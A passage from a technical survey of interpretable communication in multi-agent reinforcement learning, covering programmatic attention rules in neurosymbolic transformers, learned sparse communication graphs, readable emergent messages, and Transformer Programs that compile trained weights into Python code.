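Here $a_t$ are the oracle's actions, and $a_t^P$ are the actions that the same network produces when program $P$ limits whom each agent hears from. The first term sums the absolute differences between these actions, and the second penalises the busiest agent as before.

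Suppose program P1 changes the actions by a total of 3.0 per step and has a maximum degree of 4, while P2 changes them by 1.8 but has a maximum degree of 7. With $\tilde\lambda = 0.5$, P1 scores −5.0 per step and P2 scores −5.3, so P1 is better. With $\tilde\lambda = 0.3$, the scores are −4.2 and −3.9, so P2 is better. Inala and colleagues tried values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

The search takes 10,000 steps and requires thousands of these scores, so each must take little computation. Inala and colleagues run the oracle 300 times and store its states, observations, attention weights and actions. To score a program, they apply its rules to the stored observations and recompute the actions, without running a new simulation.

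The drawback is that the stored situations are only those the oracle encounters. An agent following the program may drift slightly off the oracle's path and reach positions where the search never tested the rules. Inala and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their results are good despite it. Simulating every candidate afresh would avoid the problem but take much more computation.

The score compares actions and does not measure how closely the program's choices match the oracle's attention weights. This is reasonable if many sets of weights lead to the same action, because the program then doesn't need to reproduce any one of them exactly. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) recounts experiments on language tasks in which Jain and colleagues constructed attention weights very different from the learned ones, yet the model's predictions barely changed. However, the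 program can't be taken as an explanation of the oracle's attention, because it may select senders to whom the oracle gave little weight, as long as the actions come out about the same.

Outside the search, Inala and colleagues vary the number of rules from two to five and compare a basic set of features with one that adds products of coordinates. With the four values of $\tilde\lambda$, this makes up to 32 combinations. They choose the combination that performs best on separate validation runs and use the communication degree to break near-ties. Readability isn't part of the score or this final choice.

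### Masking and retraining

The program then goes into the network, where it turns soft attention into hard attention by selecting which agents can have any influence. The network's attention weights, renormalised over the selected agents, still determine how much influence each one has. After training, one of two selected agents could have a weight of 0.99, leaving the other with almost no influence.

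The rest of the network was trained to receive a blend of messages from all the agents, so it performs worse when it receives messages from only two or three. The last stage retrains it in the same way, with the program fixed and the new weights in place of the soft ones. This takes 1,000 simulated runs, compared with 10,000 originally. Because the team now acts under the program during training, the network can also learn to handle the situations that the program creates.

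The task with unlabelled goals, described below, has two rounds of messages per time step. An agent's second message can depend on what it heard in the first round, so information can travel along two edges before any agent acts. Each round has its own program, and the search for one round's program leaves soft attention in place in the other round. The search therefore never scores the two programs together, and the network adapts to the pair only when it is retrained.

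### The three tasks

Inala and colleagues tested the method on three two-dimensional navigation tasks. Two are formation tasks, in which agents in groups fly to assigned goals. The reward at each step is minus the total distance to the goals, with a penalty for each pair of agents closer than twice the collision distance.

In *random-cross*, up to four groups start on the four sides of a field and cross to the opposite side. Each group is present with probability 0.33, so an agent has to find out whether there is anyone to avoid. In *random-grid*, three groups start in a row and each moves to an adjacent cell of a three-by-three grid, so which agents matter to each other depends on where they are going.

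In the *unlabelled-goals* task, the agents must divide an equal number of goals among themselves. An agent's action is a set of weights over the goals, which determines its direction of travel. The reward is the sum of the largest weight that any agent puts on each goal, minus the number of goals. The loss is the negative of the reward, so it is zero only when every goal has an agent fully committed to it.

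All the methods compared except full attention have the same limit on incoming edges, with the number of rules equal to the number of neighbours in the other methods. The maximum degree therefore differs between the limited methods only because of outgoing edges, which depend on how many messages the busiest sender has to send. Inala and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

| Method | How an agent gets its senders | Result compared with the retrained program |
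|---|---|---|
| Full attention | It hears from everyone | Similar loss on the formation tasks, slightly lower loss on unlabelled goals |
| Distance | It hears from the *k* nearest agents | Higher loss on the formation tasks, about the same loss but a higher degree on unlabelled goals |
| Top-*k* attention | It hears from the *k* agents with the largest soft weights | Higher maximum degree |
| Program without retraining | It uses the same rules | Higher loss |
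| Deterministic rules only | It uses rules without `random` | Similar loss but more outgoing edges on the formation tasks, higher loss but a lower degree on unlabelled goals |
| Decision tree | A tree trained on centrally computed graphs decides | Higher degree on all three tasks |

### What the comparisons show

The method performs best on the formation tasks. The retrained program does about as well as the network in which every agent communicates with every other, and it has the fewest edges at its busiest agent of all the methods in the main comparison. Two rules are enough on *random-grid*.

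Top-*k* attention shows that limiting each receiver's incoming edges isn't enough. In the attention maps for *random-cross*, many agents ask the same few senders, so the number of incoming edges stays low while some agents must send messages to a large part of the team. Removing `random` from the language has a similar effect. The loss stays about the same, but the number of outgoing edges rises. This is the most direct evidence that random choice spreads the load, because the rest of the method is unchanged.

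The decision tree is a weaker comparison. Inala and colleagues solved a central optimisation problem at each time step to get a graph with few incoming and outgoing edges for every agent, then trained the tree to reproduce these graphs. They conclude from the tree's high degree that rules have to operate on lists. But the high degree could also come from the tree's different training target, because a central solver can coordinate the agents in ways that no single agent can work out from its own observations.

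The distance baseline, in which agents hear only from their nearest neighbours, fails on *random-cross*. When all four groups are present, they have to take curved paths around each other, but a group that is alone, as happens in about 40% of draws, can go straight to its goal. The baseline agents take the curved path in both cases because their neighbours all belong to their own group and can't tell them whether other groups are present. Agents with the learned program ask a distant agent and choose the right path.

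However, some of this difference may come from the architecture. Every agent can see the others' positions, but in the transformer these observations affect the agent's action only through the attention weights and the messages. If the network's final layers also received the positions, it might detect an empty field without communication, and the distance baseline might then do better.

On unlabelled goals, the program only matches the distance baseline's loss and is slightly worse than full attention, though its maximum degree is lower. Without any communication, the loss is 4.13, much higher than the program's. But a designer who cares mainly about performance on this task could use the rule "ask the nearest agents" and skip the search.

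Retraining makes the results harder to interpret because it adapts the network to whichever senders the program selects. A good final loss therefore doesn't prove that these particular senders were important. None of the baselines selects the same number of senders entirely at random and then retrains in the same way. That control would be easy to run and worth including in tests of any such system. If random selection did as well as the program, the rule would be readable but would contribute little to the network's performance.

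A conference reviewer of Inala and colleagues' paper questioned the significance of the findings because many of the error bars overlap. The bars show standard deviations across seeds. With 20 seeds, the uncertainty of an average is about 4.5 times smaller than the standard deviation, so the averages may really differ even when the bars overlap. The overlap does matter to someone who will train only one system, because a single run of a worse method may well beat a single run of a better one.

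Another reviewer asked what happens when messages get lost. The published appendix includes a version of *random-grid* in which each link fails half of the time. The program again performs about as well as full attention and has a lower degree, but the best program has four rules instead of two. With four requests, an agent receives two messages on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of receiving no messages is about 6%, compared with 25% for two requests.

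The evidence is still limited to navigation. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Inala and colleagues' paper but said the main thing missing was a test on a broader range of problems.

### How readable the result is

The rules fully determine whom an agent asks. The system runs these rules directly, so they describe that choice exactly. A reader can also work out what the rules do in untested situations. For instance, if every other agent is less than 3.41 away, rule 2 has no one to choose from, so the builder has to decide what should happen.

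Rule 2 depends only on distance, although Inala and colleagues describe it as choosing a random agent in the other group. Their description fits while the two groups are far apart. When the groups meet in the middle, however, rule 2 excludes nearby agents from the other group, which are the ones an agent might hit.

Rule 1 is also less intuitive than it looks. It does not fully match the explanation Inala and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, that an agent should talk to its nearest neighbour in its direction of travel. The rule's filter removes only the directions between −180° and −106°, a wedge of 74°. If angles run anticlockwise from the right-hand side of the field, as is usual, this wedge lies behind agents moving right and in front of agents moving left. Both groups use the same rule, so agents moving left ignore some of the neighbours directly ahead. It can be clear what a short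 rule does but not why it works, or whether the search settled on that threshold by chance.

Other programs in the same language are harder to read. The hand-designed features include the coordinates, length and angle of every vector that an agent knows. In the formation tasks, these vectors are its position, its goal and the relative position of the other agent, which gives 12 features even without the products of coordinates. A condition can weight each feature differently, and a filter can combine several conditions. For *random-grid*, Inala and colleagues explain the program with maps of the field that show which positions each rule favours. One rule picks a random agent in the direction of the goal, presumably to plan the route, and the other favours nearby agents, presumably to avoid collisions. The maps make this clear, but only for the configurations they show.

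A reviewer objected that it is misleading to call two simple rules a program, and that the rules are specific to the problem. The language does lack loops and variables, and one rule can't use another's result. The search finds the conditions and weights, but people chose the features and the two permitted rule forms with navigation in mind. The small size also makes the result readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling, limits their depth to four because people find large programs hard to understand, even though greater depth allows stronger policies.

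Neural networks still do most of the computation. If two agents collide, the rules show whether one had asked the other for a message, but not whether the message contained the sender's goal, whether the receiver used it, or why the receiver moved as it did. Inala and colleagues leave analysis of the messages' contents to future work.

An agent has to observe every other agent before it can choose whom to ask, and another reviewer called this a very strong assumption for a method meant to save bandwidth. Inala and colleagues reply in the paper that cameras or laser scanners can supply the positions without communication. For an agent out of range, they suggest marking its position as missing or using its most recent message. They didn't test either option in these experiments.

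Inala and colleagues did no user study, which was normal in this field. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, note that researchers usually present a few programs and claim that they are interpretable, without evaluating this systematically. They add that writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable, since a neural network can also be written as a program.

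Bashir and colleagues' alternative is an automatic test in which one language model explains a program without programming jargon and another tries to rebuild the program using only that explanation. The score measures how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's, taking the best of five attempts. On programs that play a strategy game, the score fell as they added more lines of useless code. They still regard studies with people as the best evidence, because a language model may know more or less than the intended reader.

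A builder can also quickly check a rule for agents by rebuilding a program from its plain-language description and comparing the two programs' choices on stored observations. This shows how often the description is wrong. For example, a program rebuilt from "ask the nearest agent ahead and a random agent in the other group" would need each agent's direction of travel and group as inputs, and it would choose differently from the original whenever the groups are close together.

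### Later work

Inala's thesis, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Robust and Reliable Intelligent Systems* (2022), presents neurosymbolic transformers alongside models in which a program switches between a few simple controllers. It describes the learned models as human-readable and able to cope with unseen situations. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists neurosymbolic transformers among approaches that explain a policy by representing it as a program. That classification fits only partly, since only the choice of senders is a program.

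The more recent *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes the whole policy a program, a Python function that a language model writes and all agents run. The system tests the function in simulation and returns the results to the language model, which writes a better version. This replaces the random steps of MCMC with edits by a model that can read the code, and it needs no oracle. The function also receives each agent's number, so agents with identical code can divide up the work without choosing at random. This leaves no neural messages or actions to explain, but the code has to do everything the neural part does in Inala and colleagues' system, so it may become much longer than two rules.

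## Learning sparse links between agents and making their messages readable

Most systems learn the links together with the agents' behaviour, rather than searching for written rules as Inala and colleagues do. The builder then gets a graph but no written rule that explains it, and has to work out how much they can learn from the graph alone. Other researchers focus on making the messages readable. In this section, an edge is a link from one agent to another at a single time step or, for teams of language models, in a single round of discussion.

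### Attention weights as a graph

*TarMAC* uses soft attention to match each receiver's query with message signatures. Each message has a signature of 16 numbers and content of 32. In one test, four agents search a 50 × 50 image for coloured shapes, and each sees only a small patch around itself. When all four look for red, they succeed 89.5% of the time, whether they use attention or receive a plain average of the messages. When the goals are red, red, green and blue, the success rate is 85.8% with attention, 82.4% with averaging and 69.1% without communication. This fits the idea that targeting matters when receivers need different information, although the 3.4-point difference between attention and averaging is only about one standard error.

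The weights are easy to follow in a small team. In one run, agent 2 passes over a blue shape, and agent 4, which is looking for blue, starts to put a high weight on agent 2. Agent 4 later reaches the shape. *TarMAC* suggests that the signature carries the colour and the content carries the location, but this is a guess based on the agents' behaviour.

Counting links in larger teams requires a cutoff, because soft attention gives every sender some weight. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars, *TarMAC* counts how many cars each car attends to with a weight above 0.1. But if a car spread its attention evenly over 20 cars, each would get a weight of 0.05, and the count would be zero even though the car receives messages from all of them.

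The cars succeed 84.6% of the time with one round of messages per step and 97.1% with two, compared with 78.9% for CommNet, an earlier system that averages all messages. The second round is worth having, but it makes the graph harder to read because information can also travel between cars indirectly.

Softmax weights are also relative, so a sender's weight can fall just because another agent joined the team. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train. The remedy was to pass each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a number between zero and one without comparing it to the other scores. This also makes the weights easier to interpret, because a weight of 0.9 means the same thing whatever the team's size, and a receiver can give every sender a low weight.

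### Gates that silence a sender

IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) presented in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, produces exact zeros. Each agent has a gate $g_j$ that is either 0 or 1, and agent $i$ receives

$$c_i = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C \sum_{j \neq i} g_j h_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the sender's internal state, $J$ is the number of agents and $C$ is a learned matrix. The system treats opening the gate as an action and learns it by reinforcement, so no gradient has to pass through the gate itself.

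An agent's gate either sends the same vector to every other agent or sends nothing. A team of ten can therefore produce only $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different graphs, compared with $2^{90}$ if every link could open separately. The graph shows which agents are broadcasting, but not which agents need the broadcast.

Singh and colleagues tested the gates on a grid where predators with limited vision search for a stationary prey. When the predators compete for reward, they communicate while searching and stop communicating once they reach the prey. The prey, trained alongside the predators, learns to stay silent, since broadcasting would give away its location. These patterns are easy to interpret because each agent has an obvious reason to talk or keep quiet.

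When the predators share their success, however, the gates stay open almost all the time, so Singh and colleagues suggest fixing them at 1 in such tasks. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the gates stayed open in their own cooperative tests. A builder who wants a sparse graph in a cooperative team therefore has to penalize communication, for example by adding a penalty on the graph's maximum degree.

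Gates can be combined with attention. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ATOC, in which an agent that decides to communicate forms a group with nearby agents. G2ANet, described in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), uses hard attention to decide whether agents communicate and soft attention to weight the messages. *TarMAC* reports that adding its attention to IC3Net cut the average time for ten predators to reach the prey on a 20 × 20 grid from 52.4 steps to 41.7 with one round of communication and 35.6 with two.

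A gate can also follow a fixed rule. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, gives each agent a "belief", a probability distribution over eight categories that a small network computes from the agent's internal state. Agent $i$ communicates with agent $j$ if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their previous beliefs exceeds a threshold:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b^i \,\|\, b^j) = \sum_k b^i(k) \log \frac{b^i(k)}{b^j(k)} > \epsilon .$$

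The divergence is zero for identical beliefs and grows as they move apart, but it depends on the order in which the beliefs are compared. Suppose one agent's belief over two categories is (0.9, 0.1) and the other's is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other, so a threshold of 0.5 opens only one of the two links.

This resembles a programmatic rule, "communicate if you disagree", but the eight categories have no assigned meaning. A reader can see that two agents disagree but not what they disagree about. Each agent also needs the others' previous beliefs to compute the gate. Kaman treats these as already available, but a real team would have to send them over the network too. Kaman also writes that all agents communicate at the first step, even though all beliefs start out equal, so every divergence is zero and every gate should be shut.

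On a 10 × 10 grid, IC3Net did better than the rule at every threshold. On a 20 × 20 grid, the rule at the best of four thresholds averaged 73.8 steps with a success rate of 42%, compared with 75.3 steps and 31% for IC3Net. But *TarMAC* reports 52.4 steps for IC3Net with the same grid size, number of agents, field of view and time limit. Kaman's IC3Net baseline may therefore have been poorly trained, in which case beating it by 1.5 steps is weak evidence for the rule.

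### Learned graphs, fixed graphs and bandwidth

CommFormer (Hu et al., 2024) learns the communication graph itself. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) describes its training as bi-level optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The sparse version uses the same learned graph at every step, so an inspector needs to look at only one graph, but that graph can't show why an agent received a message at a particular moment.

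A fixed graph also works poorly for some tasks. Two cars need to communicate when they approach the same junction, so the pairs that need a link change all the time. Canesse and colleagues left the sparse version out of their traffic test for this reason. On the predator task, a version that kept half of the links did worse than the full graph, and its results varied more.

Zhu and colleagues' own system recomputes the links from the current messages. It scores each pair of agents, sets scores below a threshold to zero and multiplies the messages by the remaining scores. The receiver combines the incoming messages into one vector and uses it as an attention query over the objects it sees. An observer can read off one set of weights for the senders and another for the objects, but the object weights don't show which sender influenced them.

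A builder can also choose a sparse graph in advance instead of learning one. In an exponential graph, the agents form a numbered ring, and each receives messages from the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places behind it. In a team of 20, each agent receives from five others and sends to five, so the graph has 100 edges instead of 380 and every agent has a degree of 10. Information can still travel between any two agents in at most four steps. If the agents use only one distance per step and cycle through 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the graph has 20 edges at a time, and information can reach everyone in five steps. The graph is the same in every situation, so it can't be used to learn about a particular one, but after an accident investigators can use it to trace whose information could have reached the agent that failed.

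Cutting links is only one way to save bandwidth. Canesse and colleagues compare systems under a common budget,

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that each agent sends to, $k$ is the number of rounds per step and $d$ is the number of values in a message. With $\beta = 8$, an agent can send eight numbers to everyone, 16 numbers to half of the team, or four numbers to everyone in each of two rounds.

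Their own system, SLIM, keeps all the links and shrinks the messages. It has a separate module for communication, so an agent can send small messages without having to make its decisions from a small vector. At $\beta = 64$, its predators averaged 12.6 steps on the medium task, compared with 14.1 for CommFormer and 17.9 for TarMAC. It also lost less performance than the others as the budget shrank.

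This saves bandwidth but doesn't make the communication easier to read, because the graph stays dense and a small message isn't necessarily simple. *TarMAC* found that messages of a single number worked almost as well as messages of 64 numbers, perhaps because different ranges of one number can stand for different things. In tasks where old observations still matter, SLIM's agents also store all past messages and attend to them later, so the edges at one step don't show everything that influenced an action.

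### Requesting part of another agent's observation

Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, make both the links and the messages more readable. They apply their method to tasks in which each observation is a table of groups, with several entities in each group. In one task, six agents attack a simulated company network with nine subnets of up to 16 computers each. At each step, communication works as follows:

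1. The receiver computes a query from its observation and from a record of which entries it can see.
2. It selects a group, such as a subnet, and then one agent to ask about that group.
3. That agent selects an entity in the group, such as a computer, that best matches the query.
4. It returns the entity's address and its exact row of features from the table.

Each selection is a hard choice that the system trains with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Choosing in stages requires 9 + 5 + 16 = 30 scores instead of the 9 × 5 × 16 = 720 needed to cover every combination of group, sender and entity.

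The table shows results on the attack task for one of two training algorithms. CACOM tailors a vector to each receiver, while T2MAC sends vectors to selected teammates.

| Method | Reward | Kilobytes per receiver per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 990 | 0 |
| T2MAC | 1,554 | 134.2 |
| CACOM | 1,692 | 36.8 |
| HiComm | 1,941 | 7.7 |
| Everyone's full observations | 2,110 | 8,420.6 |

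With the other algorithm, HiComm's reward was 1,527, below T2MAC's 1,623. HiComm had the highest reward of the three communication methods in the other nine comparisons, which also covered football and combat games.

An engineer could log each exchange as a sentence, such as "agent 2 asked agent 5 about subnet 3 and received the entry for computer 7". The query is still an opaque vector, but the sender uses it only to choose which entry to return. The log wouldn't show why the receiver chose that subnet or what it did with the answer. Zhao and colleagues evaluate reward and bandwidth, so their results don't show how much such a log would help a person. The method also requires observations that are already divided into meaningful groups.

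### Finding rules in an invented language

Agents that can't send table entries can use discrete messages, which are sequences of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A person can tabulate and compare these messages, but their meanings emerge during training.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for these meanings automatically. They study a game in which a speaker sees an image and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick out the image from several candidates. Suppose a speaker produces these messages:

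| Image | Message |
|---|---|
| Red circle | 5-2-7 |
| Red square | 5-2-9 |
| Blue circle | 5-4-7 |
| Blue square | 5-4-9 |

ASRD first groups the messages by one property, such as colour. Within each group, it finds the positions where the symbol never changes. Here the red group always has 5 in the first position and 2 in the second, and the blue group has 5 and 4. If several positions vary together, ASRD treats them as a combination. Finally, it drops positions that have the same symbol in every group, such as the first position, which is always 5. The second symbol therefore stands for colour, and grouping by shape shows that the third stands for shape.

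In one experiment, the images showed two shapes in different arrangements, and each message had ten symbols. ASRD found that seven of the ten never changed. The other three indicated, for example, whether both shapes were filled, but none indicated how the shapes were arranged. This may help explain why listeners chose the right image only 23.5% of the time. The extracted rules are useful for debugging here because they show what the speaker leaves out.

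Listeners can be accurate even when a language is hard to read. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, they were right about 95% of the time, but the rules were much less informative. For one speaker, each rule linked a whole sequence of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding", so the parts of the message had no separate meanings. Messages were also barely more alike for images with similar attributes. Vanderplaetse and colleagues suggest that the varied photographs were easier to tell apart.

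The rules also work in only one direction, because a symbol that always appears with a property can also appear without it. In the shape experiment, a 10 in the second variable position appears for empty squares or crosses, but also for filled circles. Before using ASRD's rules as a dictionary, a builder should check how often each pattern occurs without the property. For the shape images, Vanderplaetse and colleagues also left out any message that made up less than 15% of the messages for a given combination, so the rules don't cover a speaker's rarer messages.

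### Teaching agents a language

A builder can avoid most of this decoding by choosing the language the agents use. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents a small language in which a predator can report that it sees prey to the north, south, east, west or centre. A hand-written program generates the correct description of each observation. While learning the task, the agents also learn to produce these descriptions and to match them with observations.

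Toquebiau and colleagues compared this with a system inspired by a 2024 method of Li and colleagues, which keeps messages as vectors but trains them to lie close to the vector for the correct description. An observer can translate such a message by looking up the nearest description. But unlike a message made of words, the vector can affect the receiver in ways the translation leaves out, because it rarely matches the description's vector exactly.

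The agents that sent words outperformed this system on all five tasks and averaged 1.19 words per message instead of four numbers. Their internal vectors also clustered more clearly by prey location, with a silhouette score of 0.59 compared with 0.06. The silhouette score measures how well groups separate and has a maximum of 1.

But better performance doesn't prove that the messages were responsible, because agents that learned the language but never communicated also did better than agents with neither language nor communication. Learning to describe what they saw evidently improved how the agents processed their own observations.

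Mixing agents from separate training runs gives better evidence about the messages, because agents from other runs wouldn't understand a private code developed on top of the official meanings. In mixed teams, the success rate of the language-trained agents fell only moderately, and they remained the best in every combination. The success rate of agents whose vectors only imitated language fell about as much as that of agents with an invented code. Agents from separate runs may also have learned to move differently, so misunderstood messages may not account for all of these drops.

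### Symbols packed into one vector

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herm, a system in which agents send vectors that a person can take apart by calculation. Herm gives each entity, attribute and value its own vector, mostly chosen at random. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little when added together. Herm "binds" each attribute to its value with an operation that another operation can approximately undo. It then adds up the pairs for each entity, binds each sum to that entity's identity, and adds the results together.

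Herm binds vectors by circular convolution, but multiplying them entry by entry shows the idea more simply. Take these four vectors:

- colour = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)
- red = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)
- shape = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- circle = (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1)

Multiplying colour by red and shape by circle, then adding the two results, gives the message (2, −2, −2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). To find the colour, a reader multiplies the message by the colour vector, which gives (2, 2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of this result with red is 8, and with circle it is 0, so the colour is red. There is no noise in this example because the four vectors are exactly perpendicular. With random vectors, the other pairs leave some noise, and the reader chooses the closest value.

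Song and colleagues report that, in a game where agents gather food, the decoded messages matched hand-written descriptions of the observations almost perfectly. Decoding became more accurate with more dimensions, and most tests used between 64 and 256. The readable format didn't reduce performance in this game. On an 11 × 11 grid, the full system scored 96.1, while a version with learned neural messages scored 74.3. Noise also lowered its scores less in most tests. In a simple corridor task with four agents, Herm scored 92.7 under the strongest one-step attack on the messages, while another system designed for robustness fell from 99.3 to 0.

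The drawback is heavy communication, since every agent sends every other agent a long vector containing everything it sees and its recent actions. The receiver mixes these messages, and a neural network turns the result into an action. Decoding the messages therefore shows what information the receiver had, but not which parts affected its action.

### Testing whether the receiver uses the message

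A message can accurately describe the state of the world and still have no effect on the agent that receives it. Suppose a predator sends "north" exactly when the prey is to the north, and its teammate then moves north. The teammate may have moved because it saw the prey, not because of the message. ASRD analyses only the speaker's messages, so it can't distinguish these cases. Zhu and colleagues train a network to make messages predictive of the sender's own actions, but accurate predictions don't show that any receiver uses the messages.

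The test is to change the message and nothing else. The experimenter saves the receiver's observation $o$ and memory $h$, runs its policy once with message $m$ and once with another message $m'$, and compares the action probabilities:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\, \pi(a \mid o, h, m) - \pi(a \mid o, h, m') \,\big| .$$

Suppose the message "north" makes the receiver move up with probability 0.55 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.15. If "south" gives down a probability of 0.55 and each other move 0.15, the difference is 0.4. If the receiver ignores the message, the difference is zero, however accurate the message is. The replacement should be a message that agents actually send, because an unfamiliar vector can change the action simply because it is unfamiliar.

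Toquebiau and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They put trained agents in an empty arena, inserted messages about prey in each direction and compared the action probabilities with those for no message. Agents generally became more likely to move in the announced direction. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to move west without a message. The test measured relative change, which is smaller when the starting probability is high. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is a 100% increase, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is only 17%.

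Tests in an empty arena show that messages can influence an agent that sees nothing useful. Repeating the test on situations saved from real runs would show how much messages matter in normal operation. The same approach can check an extracted rule. If the second symbol supposedly means colour, changing only that symbol should make the listener choose an image of a different colour, while changing a symbol that supposedly means nothing should have no effect.

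### Teams of language models

Agents built on large language models can write to each other in ordinary language, so a person can read every message without a decoder, but the amount of text is a problem. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team's communication pattern can be represented as a graph, which software can then optimise. For example, G-Designer generates a graph suited to each task. Zhao and colleagues class G-Designer with methods that save bandwidth by removing some links without changing the form of the messages.

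Removing links usually reduces token use by a smaller percentage than the percentage of links removed. Suppose six agents debate a question. In each round, every agent reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, reads the others' latest answers of 500 tokens each and writes a new answer of 500 tokens. If everyone reads everyone else, the team processes 24,000 tokens per round. If each agent reads only two neighbours, the total is 15,000. This removes 60% of the links but only 37.5% of the tokens, because every agent still reads the prompt and writes an answer. Removing a link can improve accuracy by shielding an agent from a persuasive mistake, or reduce it by keeping the only correct answer from reaching that agent.

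Token counts and accuracy don't measure whether pruning makes a discussion easier to inspect. Researchers could test this by giving people full and pruned transcripts of failed discussions, asking them to find the message that introduced the error, and comparing how often they succeed and how long they take.

The influence of readable messages still needs testing, because an agent may write that a colleague convinced it when it would have given the same answer anyway. The experimenter can replace the colleague's message with one that argues for a different answer, then rerun the next step. Language models' outputs vary, so each version needs several runs. In the debate above, testing every link in a round this way takes 30 comparisons for the full graph and 12 for the sparse one.

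## Training a transformer that converts into code

Tracr turns a program into transformer weights, but someone has to write the program first. Someone who has only examples of a task can instead train a transformer under constraints that make its trained weights correspond to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) showed how to do this, and later papers changed both the constraints and how the code is extracted. In this section, an edge is a link from one token position to another through one attention head.

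### Variables in slots, attention by matching

Transformer Programs keep Tracr's layout, in which every variable has its own slot in the residual stream, but training determines what each slot contains. A variable takes one of *k* values, so its slot has *k* entries, with a 1 for the current value and zeros elsewhere. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head or MLP then appends a new slot instead of adding its output to the existing numbers, so no module can change an earlier variable.

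A head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A rule called the predicate determines which query values match which key values. It is a *k* × *k* matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value matches a single key value. Each position copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the first token if nothing matches, so every such head gives each position one incoming edge. The head copies a single value because an average of several might not be one of the *k* permitted values.

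In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers, as in "a1b2b2a", and the model must output the number that followed the final letter earlier in the sequence, here 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a model with two layers of one head each, which got every test example right. The first head copies each token to the next position, so the position that holds "1" also stores "a". The second head compares the current token with these stored tokens, matches the final "a" to the position that stores "a", and copies the "1" from there.

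In simplified form, the extracted predicate for the first head looks like this:

```
def match(query_position, key_position):
    if query_position == 2: return key_position == 1
    if query_position == 3: return key_position == 2
    if query_position == 4: return key_position == 3
    ...
```

A person would write the rule as `key_position == query_position - 1`, but the learned version is a list of cases, so it has no entry for positions beyond the training length.

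Some heads add up a variable over all matching positions instead of copying a value. If that variable is 1 everywhere, the sum is the number of matches. Each MLP reads two variables and outputs one value, so a table can describe it completely. With *k* = 8 and two non-numerical inputs, the table has 64 rows.

These choices are all discrete, and a single head that reads two variables with eight possible values each has 2³ × 8⁸, or about 134 million, possible settings. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the settings with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, they take the most probable option for each choice and print the result as Python. This code computes the same function as the discretised network, so a programmer can set breakpoints in a debugger and inspect the model as it runs.

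The last step of the program is harder to read than the explicit rules that produce each variable. For each variable, a linear classifier adds a learned amount to the score of each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total.

### What these programs looked like in 2023

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and eight for the others. The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks. They got 98.4% right on "double histogram", which requires counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often, and 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency.

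Training seldom found the program a person would write. One sorting program of about 300 lines was over 99% accurate, but it relied on many small hints. For example, one head looks for a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones, and finding either number raises the score for outputting it at those positions. Such hints work well on short lists with few symbols. When Friedman and colleagues raised both the vocabulary size and the maximum length to 16, the programs did much worse, and in the hardest case they fell more than 50 points behind standard transformers.

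The architecture could represent better solutions than training found. Reversing a string needs only two layers with one head each, but a model of that size trained from a random start reached only about 24% accuracy on strings of up to 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues set the heads' choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When they left one attention component at a time randomly initialized, every run stayed below 45% in three of the four cases, so the difficult part was evidently finding the right attention pattern.

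The method also worked on some language tasks. To keep the variables discrete, the model represented each word as a combination of a few learned categories. When finding names in news articles, the program achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that always gives a word its most common label. In the code, for instance, a preceding "at" or "in" makes a place name more likely. On three of four text classification tasks, however, the program beat a baseline that simply counts words by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, so those tasks provide little evidence of whether it can use word order.

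### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make the search easier. Their main change for training is to blend Gumbel-softmax with a noisy version of sparsemax:

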